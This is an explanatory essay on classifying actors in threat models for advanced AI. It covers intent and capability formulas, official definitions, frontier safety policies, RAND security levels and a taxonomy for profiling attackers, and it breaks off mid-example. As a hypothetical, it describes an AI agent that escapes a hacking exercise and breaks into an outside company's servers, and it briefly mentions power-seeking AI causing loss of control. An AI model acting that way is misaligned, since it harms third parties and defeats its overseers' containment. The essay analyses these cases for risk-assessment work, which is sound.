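# Classifying actors in threat models for advanced AI by conflicting interests, grievances, capability and intent

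## What a threat model is and how it describes actors

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what route and with what means. Network security engineers, military planners and counter-terrorism officials write them, as do, more recently, companies and governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Defenders can't protect against everything, so they write down the harms that matter, the people or organisations that could cause them and the steps those actors would have to take, then decide where to direct money and attention. For example, backups help a hospital recover if criminals lock its files for ransom, but they do little against a foreign intelligence service that reads the files quietly, which calls for encryption and monitoring.

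Most threat models for advanced AI sort actors by what they want and what they can do. This works well enough for a terrorist group, but much less well for a private company that builds a system able to find flaws in software, sells access to it and wishes nobody harm. Whether such a company belongs in a threat model depends on whether an actor must intend to start a conflict to count as a threat, and official definitions of "threat" differ on this.

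### The terms

An actor is a state, firm, group, person or AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) whose actions the threat model describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, lists states, militaries, intelligence agencies, AI developers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations. The list is mixed, with terrorists included because of their aims and AI developers presumably because of what they make.

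Actors have conflicting interests when one actor's gain leaves another with less of what it wants. For example, the United States uses export controls on advanced chips to limit China's access to computing power, and China is building up its own chipmakers to make the controls less effective. Most conflicts of interest, such as the one between two bakeries on the same street, are far more ordinary and end peacefully.

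A grievance is an actor's belief that another actor has wronged it. An engineer who thinks her employer sacked her unfairly has a grievance, whether or not she is right and whatever she does about it. She may sue, complain to her friends, wipe a server or do nothing.

Capability means the skills, money, people, equipment and time that an actor can bring to a harmful act. A gang that buys ready-made attack code on a criminal marketplace raises its capability without gaining new skills. Uplift is an increase in capability that comes from access to an AI system. A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an AI system that helps defenders find weak points in their software can also help attackers exploit those weak points faster.

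Hostile intent is an aim to harm another actor or start a conflict with it. For example, a group that writes malware to black out a rival country has hostile intent. An adversary is an actor that the analyst treats as hostile. Definitions vary on whether the analyst must first show that the actor has hostile intent.

An actor aims at a harm when the harm is its purpose or a step towards its purpose, so its plan fails if the harm does not happen. It merely foresees a harm when it expects the harm as a by-product but would be content if it did not occur. It carelessly risks a harm when it knows the harm is possible and goes ahead without good reason or reasonable precautions. The malicious program NotPetya, which the Federation of American Scientists uses as an example of escalating cyber risk, spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target.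 Its makers aimed to harm that target, but the damage alone does not show whether they also aimed at the wider harm, foresaw and accepted it, or carelessly risked it.

The same distinctions apply to the company with the flaw-finding system. If it learns from its own tests that the system will give criminals real help and releases it anyway, it foresees harm. If it suspects this but skips the tests, it risks harm carelessly. In both cases the company may be seeking only market share, so neither amounts to hostile intent as defined here.

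### Two formulas

Analysts often compress a threat model into a product. The more general of the two common formulas is:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The formula for risk combines threat (the actors, with their intentions and capabilities), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the harm that follows). It has a long history in American security policy. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues quote Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who said in 2006 that officials had to understand these three things before they spent money. In the numerical version, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. If analysts put a 10% chance on an attack against a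 port, a 50% chance on its success and the damage at 200 million dollars, the expected loss is 10 million dollars.

This is useful partly because a defender can work on whichever factor is easiest to change. Rivals can reduce vulnerability or consequences without becoming friendlier. During the Cold War, hotlines and early-warning protocols made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other. Later treaties such as New START limited the size of the arsenals, and with it the possible consequences.

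A second formula breaks down the first factor:

Threat = Intent × Capability

In *The origin of threat assessment*, Greenhough traced this formula to a 1958 article on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer. Singer worded it differently, writing that threat-perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent. A government could therefore remove a perceived threat by reducing either factor to zero, and Singer's article discussed doing so through capability, by handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat instead disappeared through the loss of intent when the Soviet Union fell.

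The version of the formula that the Federation of American Scientists used in May 2026 omits "perception" and both instances of "estimated". Singer's product is an observer's estimate, so two governments can study the same neighbour and arrive at different figures without either making a mistake in arithmetic. Without the qualifiers, threat reads like a property of the neighbour, as its population is. The Federation does consider the observer later, pointing out that outsiders can hardly verify what a rival's AI systems do or whether a human really controls them, and that in a crisis beliefs about those systems may matter more than their performance.

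Some invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the second formula behaves.

| Actor | Intent | Capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped state, almost certainly friendly | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Angry loner with hardly any skills | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The same state with a powerful AI system | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| The same loner with a powerful AI system | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.450 |
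| AI firm that wishes nobody harm | 0 | any value | 0 |

The first two actors have the same score but call for different responses. A change of government or a quarrel could turn the state hostile, so officials need to watch for these and use diplomacy, agreements and inspection. The loner already has the intent, so the task is to keep the means out of his hands. In the third and fourth rows, access to a powerful AI system barely changes the state's score but multiplies the loner's by fifty. The fifty is invented, but the direction fits the Federation of American Scientists' judgement that AI has lowered the barrier to sophisticated cyber operations. A single threat score hides whether an actor lacks intent or capability, which a defender needs to know to anticipate this change.

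The firm in the last row scores zero for intent, so multiplying the scores gives zero and the firm drops out of the threat model, however dangerous its product is. Giving it a small positive intent score would not solve this, because its critics don't suspect it of secretly wanting a war. They think it may do serious damage without wanting to. An analyst might still argue that no actor's intent is ever exactly zero, since a zero usually means only that no one has found evidence of hostility, which doesn't show that none exists.

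### Attackers who adapt

The first formula has a separate problem, which shows up as soon as its factors move together. Imagine a server that goes unpatched on half of all days. Attackers scan for unpatched servers and attack on those days only. On a bad day threat and vulnerability are both 1; on a good day both are 0. The average threat is 0.5, the average vulnerability is 0.5, and an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.25. But the attackers break in on every bad day, which is half of all days, so the true figure is 0.5. In general:

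average of (T × V) = average of T × average of V + covariance of T and V

The covariance measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together, and here it is the missing 0.25. If the attackers had struck only on days when the server was patched, the covariance would have been −0.25 and the true figure zero, but the product of the averages would still have been 0.25.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised the methods that American officials used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. His main objection was that human attackers, unlike storms, look for weaknesses such as unpatched servers. The formula treats the attacker's choice as a probability to estimate, when it is a response to what the defender does. The formula also makes no adjustment for correlations among its terms, and Cox complained that the numbers were subjective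 and the terms ambiguous. He proposed a two-level model in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the defender best off after that reply.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, strengthened the objection with a few small examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking carries out the third, avoiding the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacks that the experts called most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, copies whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed, so he makes any ranking come true, even a random one.

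A further example shows how many lives this mistake can lose. An attacker can strike one of two cities. Plan A, against the first, has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, against the second, has a 60% chance. A success against an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both cities lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either. A conventional analysis uses the correct chances for both plans but ignores what the attacker can learn, so it predicts plan B and puts the whole budget into protecting the second city. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. He goes ahead with B if it would, which has a probability of 0.6, and otherwise tries A. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

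Ezell and his co-authors defended the method, arguing that expected consequences were a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell later answered criticism by quoting the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that nobody had shown this model to be useful, and that the correlations it omits can reverse the order in which it ranks risks. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that attackers adapt and that the factors are not independent, but keeps the formula as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation".

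That seems a fair defence of the formula as a checklist. An official who asks about threat, vulnerability and consequence in turn is less likely to forget one of them, even if she never multiplies them. But it doesn't justify ranking targets by their scores, which is what Cox was attacking. It also does little to solve the second formula's problem with zero. Someone who uses intent and capability only as prompts will still ask what the AI firm intends, hear that it intends no harm, and be tempted to move on to the next actor.

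The second formula also has a correlation problem. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, observed that models of relations between nations tended to follow either military capability or mutual intent, although each should strongly affect the other. A state that sees its neighbour arming may grow hostile in response and then arm itself. Multiplying separate estimates of capability and intent leaves out this process, which can occur even if neither state began with hostile intent.

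### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) instead sorts AI risks by how the harm comes about, dividing them into misuse, accident and structure. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses an AI system to do wrong, as when criminals automate fraud. In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. Structural risk arises when AI makes harm more likely by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. The Federation of American Scientists describes several such pressures: states adopt military AI quickly because their rivals appear to be doing so, testing falls behind, and in a crisis each side may assume the worst about systems it cannot inspect.

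Of the three, only misuse assumes a hostile actor. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI, holds that accidents are to be expected wherever parts interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Such accidents don't require a hostile actor, so a threat model that records only intent and capability has no place for them.

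AI agents fit the division awkwardly. AI alignment researchers use "threat model" to mean an account of how a system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, and the *Threat Model Literature Review* collects several such accounts. In some of them, the system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, and people lose control as a result. That would be an accident from the designers' point of view, even though the system was following something very like a plan.

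A single AI developer can appear under all three headings. A thief could use its model to break into a bank. The model could delete a customer's records during a routine job. The developer could also cut its testing short because a competitor is about to launch, and the competitor could do the same when it hears about this. Only the thief has hostile intent, so a threat model that includes only hostile actors would list the thief and leave out the developer.

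## How security standards and official definitions treat intent

The official definition an analyst uses partly determines whether a threat model includes a developer that cuts its testing short as well as a thief. US Army doctrine reserves the word "threat" for actors that mean harm. The Department of Homeland Security uses it for anything that could do harm, including tornadoes. Analysts who follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) rate the intent of attackers but ignore intent for every other source of risk.

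### "Threat" and "adversary"

The Army manual *Operations* (ADP 3-0) defines a threat as any combination of actors, entities or forces with both the capability and the intent to harm US forces, US national interests or the homeland. A friendly country with a large air force lacks the intent, and a hostile militia that can't reach anything American lacks the capability, so neither is a threat. The phrase "national interests" makes the test looser than it looks, because a commander could argue that a state intends to harm American interests if it wants to push American companies out of its region, even if it plans no attack.

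US military doctrine distinguishes enemies from adversaries. An enemy is a hostile party against which US forces have authority to use force. An adversary is a potentially hostile party against which they might one day have to use force, so it may never have decided to harm anybody.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deals with hurricanes and chemical spills as well as terrorists, so it needs vocabulary that covers them all. Its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines a threat without reference to intent, as any event, person, entity or action, natural or man-made, that "has or indicates the potential to harm" people, property, information, operations or the environment. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, teaches the same definition in a course.

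The lexicon separately defines an "adversary" as a person, group, organisation or government that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Read literally, this definition covers an organisation that is already doing damage, whatever its intent, and one that has done nothing yet but intends to do damage.

A note under the same entry confuses this by distinguishing adversaries, who may have intent without capability, from threats, which have both. That is close to the Army's definition, but it contradicts the lexicon's entry for "threat", which covers tornadoes. The two can be reconciled if the note applies only to hostile actors, though its wording has no such limit. Another note, on calculating risk, defines the threat from a deliberate attacker as the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack. DHS had set up a working group to prevent this kind of confusion by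 collecting conflicting definitions from across the department and merging them into a single meaning for each term.

A well-armed rival country that has no wish to attack can therefore be an adversary but not a threat in the Army's vocabulary, while under DHS's main definitions it is a threat but not an adversary. An Army official and a DHS official could agree on every fact about the country and still appear to disagree about how dangerous it is.

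### How the NIST scheme works

NIST's method is for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to protect their own information systems. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through such a system, for example by exposing, altering or destroying data. An analyst can therefore start with what might happen to a hospital's records and then ask who or what might cause it.

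The same event can have different sources. In one of NIST's examples, a server could go offline because attackers flooded it with traffic, a malicious administrator shut it down, an honest administrator made a mistake, a part failed, or the power went out. A source can therefore be either an intent and a method aimed at exploiting a weakness, or a situation that may accidentally exploit one.

The analyst begins by assigning each source to one of four types: adversarial, accidental, structural or environmental.

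Adversarial sources are those that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on its computers and data. They can be individuals, from outsiders to privileged insiders, or groups, whether established or ad hoc. They can also be nation-states or organisations, specifically competitors, suppliers, partners and customers. Being a supplier doesn't make a company adversarial, but listing suppliers helps analysts remember to consider them. A software supplier that uses its maintenance access to copy patients' records is an adversarial source, but if it ships a faulty update that crashes the records system, the failure is structural.

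Accidental sources are ordinary users and administrators who make mistakes in their daily work. Structural sources are failures of equipment, software, or controls such as cooling and power supply. Environmental sources are outside the organisation's control and include fires, floods, earthquakes and failures of the public electricity or telephone network. NIST also lists possible events, and its list of hostile events is much longer than its list of all the others. *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of the scheme by ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, calls the hostile list a "giant list" that needs drastic cutting.

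Next come the ratings. The analyst gives each adversarial source a level from very low to very high for each of three characteristics:

- Capability covers expertise, resources and the ability to create opportunities for attack. At the top of the scale, an adversary can run several successful attacks at once and coordinate them.
- Intent covers what the adversary wants to do to the organisation and how much it cares about staying hidden.
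- Targeting covers how closely the adversary has singled out this organisation. A very low rating fits one that attacks whatever it finds, and a very high rating fits one that studies particular employees and suppliers.

For accidental, structural and environmental sources, the analyst rates only the range of effects, meaning how much of the organisation's computing they could disrupt.

The intent scale has no level for an actor that means no harm, because the analyst has already judged the source hostile by calling it adversarial. The ratings describe what kind of hostility it is. At "very low", the adversary wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and doesn't care about being detected. At "moderate", it wants particular sensitive information, or control of some of the systems, and tries to avoid detection. At "very high", it wants to cripple or destroy a core function.

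The levels have optional numerical values, from 0 for very low to 10 for very high. Unlike in the formula that multiplies intent by capability, a zero for one need not make the result zero, because NIST prescribes no rule for combining the values. An organisation could choose to multiply them, but it could also let a very high capability outweigh a very low intent.

The analyst uses these characteristics to judge how likely an adversary is to start an attack. For the other sources, the analyst judges how often the event happens, with "very high" meaning more than a hundred times a year and "very low" less than once in ten years. The analyst then judges how likely the event is to do damage once it begins, combines the two judgements into an overall likelihood, and uses that and the size of the damage to determine the level of risk.

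Suppose a hospital is worried about losing access to its records. A ransom gang has high capability, moderate intent and low targeting, since it will attack any hospital with an old server. An overworked administrator has no intent to harm, but about once a year somebody in that job wipes the wrong disk. The hospital can put both on the same scale of risk, whereas an Army-style definition would exclude the administrator from the start. The hospital may then find that a better backup routine helps with both.

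However, the scheme classifies threats from the viewpoint of a single organisation. Its accidental category covers users and administrators of the hospital's own systems. A company elsewhere that carelessly releases a powerful hacking tool is neither attacking the hospital nor making a mistake on its network.

### Hostile and non-hostile agents on one list

In *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (2007), Timothy Casey, a security specialist at Intel, defined a standard set of threat agents for risk assessments, so that colleagues who talk about "a hacker" have the same kind of person in mind. He described each agent by eight attributes, including its skill, resources, access and the legal or ethical limits it observes. Intent is also an attribute, and is either hostile or non-hostile.

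The non-hostile agents include a reckless employee who bypasses safeguards to save time and an untrained employee who misuses a system without knowing it. They also include the "information partner", an outside organisation that receives the company's confidential data and protects it poorly. The information partner is perhaps the closest match in these schemes to the careless AI firm, because both are outside organisations that do harm through poor practice, without ill will. However, the company chose to share its data with the partner, whereas a hospital may have no dealings with the developer of the model that criminals use against it.

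*Attacker Lists* (Shostack, 2014) describes Intel's library of 22 threat agents. Intel keeps the complete version confidential but has published many of the agents' names. These include competitors, vendors, terrorists, thieves, government spies and the "legal adversary", an opponent in a lawsuit. A Department of Homeland Security assessment of the information technology sector used a 16-agent version. Shostack also reproduces a list of "threat agents" from the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes guidance on secure software. That list includes organised criminals, careless people, floods and meteors.

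He doubts that such lists settle much by themselves, because teams soon start arguing about what an agent can do. The label "terrorist", for example, specifies intent but not capability, so a team may still disagree about whether the terrorist has a state sponsor and can use a government laboratory.

STIX 2.1, a standard that the industry body OASIS published in 2021, is a common language that organisations' computers use to exchange information about attacks. It defines a threat actor as a person, group or organisation believed to be acting with malicious intent. Like Singer's estimated intent, this definition depends on somebody's belief about the actor. Requiring malice suits the standard's purpose because, as CSIAC's *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats* explains, organisations share this kind of intelligence mainly to tell each other what adversaries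 are doing.

The standard lists twelve types of threat actor: activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. A competitor is a business in the same market that tries to gain an advantage over its target, usually by copying trade secrets or other commercial data.

A STIX record can also include the actor's motivation. The ten suggested values are accident, coercion, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal gain, personal satisfaction, revenge and unpredictability. Sophistication has seven levels, from "none", for people who run tools they don't understand, to "strategic", for states that can plant weaknesses in commercial products during design or manufacture. Resources have a separate scale, from an individual to a government, so an analyst can record a highly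 skilled person working alone or a wealthy organisation with little skill.

The accidental insider doesn't fit STIX's definition of a threat actor. STIX describes this person as non-hostile and describes accident as a motive of people whose intentions are harmless. This mismatch probably arose because STIX drew on Casey's library, which allows for non-hostile agents, but kept a definition that excludes them.

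### Five actors under four schemes

The effect of these differences is easiest to see by putting the same actors through several schemes:

- A rival state has strong cyber forces and no plan to attack.
- A group with a grievance against a ministry has announced that it will take down the ministry's website, but its members have little skill.
- An AI firm sells a model that finds flaws in software and wishes nobody harm.
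- A firm copies a competitor's model by sending it vast numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, in breach of the competitor's terms.
- An AI agent working on a hacking exercise leaves the test environment and breaks into an outside company's servers to get data that would help it finish the exercise.

No agency has ruled on these cases, so the verdicts below come from applying the wording of each scheme from the point of view of whoever might be harmed. The DHS column uses the department's main definitions rather than the conflicting note.

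| Actor | US Army | NIST | DHS | STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state with no plan to attack | Not a threat, but possibly an adversary | Nation-state, but no intent level fits | Threat, not an adversary | Not a threat actor |
| Aggrieved group with little skill | Not a threat | Adversarial: group with very low capability | Adversary, and a threat if it could do any harm | Threat actor: activist |
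| AI firm whose model finds flaws | Not a threat | No category | Threat, not an adversary | Not a threat actor; its model is a tool |
| Firm that copies a rival's model | Not a threat, unless it harms national interests | Adversarial: competitor | Threat and adversary | Threat actor: competitor |
| AI agent that breaks out of a test | Not a threat without intent to harm | Adversarial or structural, depending on the analyst | Threat, not an adversary | Not a threat actor |

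The rival state has high capability but no intent. An analyst who follows NIST's wording can't rate its intent, because even the lowest level describes an attacker. In practice, many analysts would probably keep it on the list as a "nation-state" with very low intent. An organisation that uses STIX has no grounds for creating a threat-actor record until somebody believes the state is acting maliciously.

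The group has the opposite profile. The Army's definition excludes it because it lacks capability, while NIST and STIX include such actors at the low end of their scales. There is a case for including them, because attackers with little skill can still cause disruption. Shostack reprints a set of fictional attackers that Microsoft staff drew up between 1999 and 2003 from FBI data on real attacks. One of them, a technician who relies on other people's tools, repeatedly knocks her local library's website offline to protest a 25-cent fine.

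Only the broad DHS definition counts the AI firm as a threat. If the firm skipped its tests, DHS has a more exact term for the result, "accidental hazard", which covers harm from negligence, error or unintended failure. NIST's categories don't fit, since the firm isn't attacking anybody and its model hasn't failed. The model's effect appears instead in the higher capability ratings of the criminals who use it. STIX records legitimate software that attackers use as a "tool", so an analyst can include the model without accusing its maker.

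The copying firm may have no wish to hurt its rival and want only a better product, with the rival's lost sales as a side effect. NIST and STIX still list competitors among hostile actors. In such a case, they appear to require only an intent to do the act, here taking something without permission, whereas the Army requires an intent to cause harm.

The same distinction leads to different views of the AI agent. The break-in was a step in its plan, so the agent intended the act in whatever sense such a system intends anything, but it did not plan to damage the outside company. The company could reasonably treat the event as an attack by an outsider, while the laboratory that ran the test could record it as a software failure. The DHS and STIX definitions are another obstacle to classifying the agent as a hostile actor, because both cover only people and groups of people.

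The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats humans, humans working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor. It also warns that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur, since weak oversight of a powerful system could allow the system itself to become a threat. The escaped agent is a small example, because the laboratory's weak containment was a vulnerability that exposed the outside company to an intruder.

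### The case for and against requiring intent

The main argument for requiring intent is that a definition without it covers almost everybody. One bad update from a large software company could wipe its customers' data, so every such company could harm information and counts as a threat under the broad definition. Most countries and every chemical plant also count. A security officer with forty suppliers learns little from hearing that all forty are threats. NIST points out that knowing what an attacker wants and whom it has targeted narrows the set of events worth considering. Analysts who ignore the attacker and rank targets by vulnerability and consequence tend to overrate attacks that hardly anyone could carry out.

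A government that treats a capable neighbour as an enemy may also help to make it one, through the cycle of suspicion and arming that Saperstein described. The label "adversary" can affect a company's business too, because American defence procurement law defines supply-chain risk by what an adversary may do to a system.

Intent also matters because hostile people adapt to defences, as Cox stressed. DHS calls the risks they pose "adaptive" and those from hazards such as tornadoes "non-adaptive". Deterrence, too, works only on somebody who can feel fear or doubt. These are reasons to record intent, but not to require it for something to count as a threat, because towns still have to prepare for tornadoes.

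The obvious objection to requiring intent is that it leaves out accidents. Users lose a service when its server goes down, whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The Cybersecurity Risk Foundation's *Threat Taxonomy* (2025) counts employees who cause trouble inadvertently among its threat agents, alongside criminals and states. CSIAC likewise warns that threats to information technology may have accidental, environmental, political or economic sources.

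The requirement also works poorly when an actor's intent changes, as when a quarrel turns a friendly state hostile or a new owner changes a company's plans. NIST cautions that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time. NIST and DHS both use the term "threat shifting" for attackers responding to defences by waiting, choosing another target, adding resources or switching methods, but it applies only to actors that are already adversaries. Neither glossary has a term for an actor that used to be harmless but no longer is. The Army's term "adversary" comes closer because it means a party that is only potentially hostile. This partly answers the objection, since an official can deny that a country is a threat and still keep watching it.

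Intent is also hard to establish in time to be useful. NIST's definition of an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and well-funded intruder that stays in a network for a long period, includes one that is only getting into position to do damage later. Until it acts, this intruder may look much like a spy who only wants to read files, so a defender who waits for proof of destructive intent may get it only when the damage occurs.

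How much evidence of intent a label requires should depend on the label's consequences. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that an actor means harm before a government uses force against it or bans it from public contracts. A hospital that hears of a new AI model that can find software flaws doesn't need such evidence to start patching its servers faster, because patching doesn't accuse anyone.

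## How AI developers and researchers profile potential attackers

A hospital can patch its servers without knowing who might attack them, but an AI developer deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of who might misuse it, because a model that is no help to a trained virologist could still help a first-year student a great deal.

Many large developers set out their assumptions about attackers in a frontier safety policy, a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the developer has to restrict access to the model or filter its answers. A rule about someone with a doctorate would apply to different models, so whether a model needs safeguards depends on the actor the rule describes as well as the weapon.

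### The actors in frontier safety policies

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of a potential attacker in the policies of the twelve developers that had published a policy by 21 April 2026. The survey, part of a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Eight of the twelve developers describe a potential attacker for at least one of these two kinds of misuse.

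| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as one with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background; moderately resourced teams with expert backing | No description |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "a determined actor" |
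| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled actors, in small cells or well-resourced groups | Expert teams, as a measure of how long an attack would take without AI |
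| Microsoft | A medium-skilled actor with a science education; an expert with a doctorate | Anyone from a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | "Novice" actors with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |

Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI don't describe an attacker for either kind of misuse.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest to describing an attacker in testable terms. An evaluator could hire a talented undergraduate, hand over the budget and see how far the student gets in three months against a replica of a power grid. To test what a "well-resourced" attacker could do, the evaluator would first have to define the term. Zhang finds that many of the policies leave open questions such as what makes somebody an expert and where the line falls between low and medium skill.

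The vagueness affects the numbers that come out of tests. Evaluators often let a model attempt a task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it about 10% of the time if it gets five attempts and about 87% of the time if it gets a hundred. The higher figure suits an attacker who has the resources to make a hundred attempts and can tell which ones worked. A hasty amateur might give up after five. According to Zhang, an evaluator can't choose between five and a hundred without knowing how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

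Several of the same developers promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model competent, motivated adversaries, and OpenAI aims to match the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. But as Zhang points out, a test can be realistic only with respect to a particular attacker. Outsiders therefore can't check these promises until the developers say which attackers they have in mind.

The survey also found very few such descriptions from the developers that may need them most, those that publish their models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A developer can't recall published weights or monitor how people use them, so it has to consider attackers before the release. DeepSeek and MiniMax both publish weights, and according to Zhang, they have mostly not made this kind of disclosure.

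Anthropic has issued three more versions of its policy since the one in the survey. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) explains that the May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The April version described "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the actor is a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it would let this team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. Anthropic suggests comparing this with what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

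That improves on "well-resourced" alone, because a tester knows roughly whom to recruit and what the model has to replace. The threshold for known weapons still covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

### RAND's five capacity levels

Developers also have to stop people from stealing their weights, and for this they have a common scale. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity:

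1. Attacks by amateurs
2. Attacks by professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. Attacks by organised cybercriminals or by insiders
4. Standard operations by institutions that are among the leaders in hacking
5. Operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority

A level 2 operation on the scale is roughly what one person who is good at information security could manage in a few weeks, with up to $10,000 and personal equipment. A level 5 operation involves the equivalent of a thousand people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their skills, in fields from hacking to spying, are years ahead of the public state of the art, and they can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

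RAND has since applied the scale to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the know-how behind advanced models. An employee could give away some of this know-how in a short conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways to attack such knowledge and matches five levels of security to the five levels of attacker. It describes the protection an insight would probably need but does not prescribe a level for any company.

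The levels describe what an operation can do, not how hostile the actor is. Motive still affects the highest levels, because the same intelligence service could run a standard operation or a top-priority one, depending partly on how badly it wants the target. A company that guards only up to level 4 is assuming that no leading service will make stealing its weights a top priority.

Google DeepMind uses the scale in its policy. The company reasons that the actors a model would help most with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights as a level 3 group could. This is a reasonable argument for moderate security if the people who steal the weights are also the ones who make the weapon, but they may be different people. A crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to a cell that could never have broken in, or an insider could post them online.

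### Zhang's six attributes

A RAND level combines staff, skill, money, time and equipment into one rating, which is useful for questions about break-ins. It is less useful for deciding how to test a model, because an attacker may have plenty of one of these and none of another. Zhang therefore rates six attributes separately, each with five tiers except infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
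|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Types prompts into existing products | Runs and controls own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Does what experts thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out the work and fixes problems alone | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
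| Organisational capacity (C) | One to four people who do everything | About 4–12 people with an informal leader | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, sustained facilities | – |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–50,000 | $50,000–1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
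| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

A profile combines one tier from each row, which allows 12,500 combinations. Analysts who are unsure can give a range. For example, T1–T3 means anyone who will spend a month or less.

Separating skill with AI from knowledge of biology or hacking is probably the most useful of these choices. People who study weapons programmes stress tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and can't fully write down. An attacker who already has it wants different help from a model than an attacker who lacks it, even if both are equally good at writing prompts.

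The evidence behind the tiers varies in quality. Zhang's evidence on money comes mainly from a study of forty jihadist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in today's dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million making the gas. Because there are so few cases at the top, Zhang treats the highest tier as provisional.

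The time tiers have weaker support. For physical attacks, they draw on a database of American terrorism in which only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. In about a fifth of those 272 cases, the attackers planned for ten days or less. For cyberattacks, the tiers draw on how long intruders stay inside a network before someone notices them, a median of fourteen days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the first source measures preparation and the second measures what happens after the break-in. The second figure also depends on how alert the victim is, so it doesn't measure how long an attacker was willing to take.

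### Two worked profiles

Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher, coded S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone and can use a shared university laboratory. They have less than $1,000 to spend and have pursued the plan for several months.

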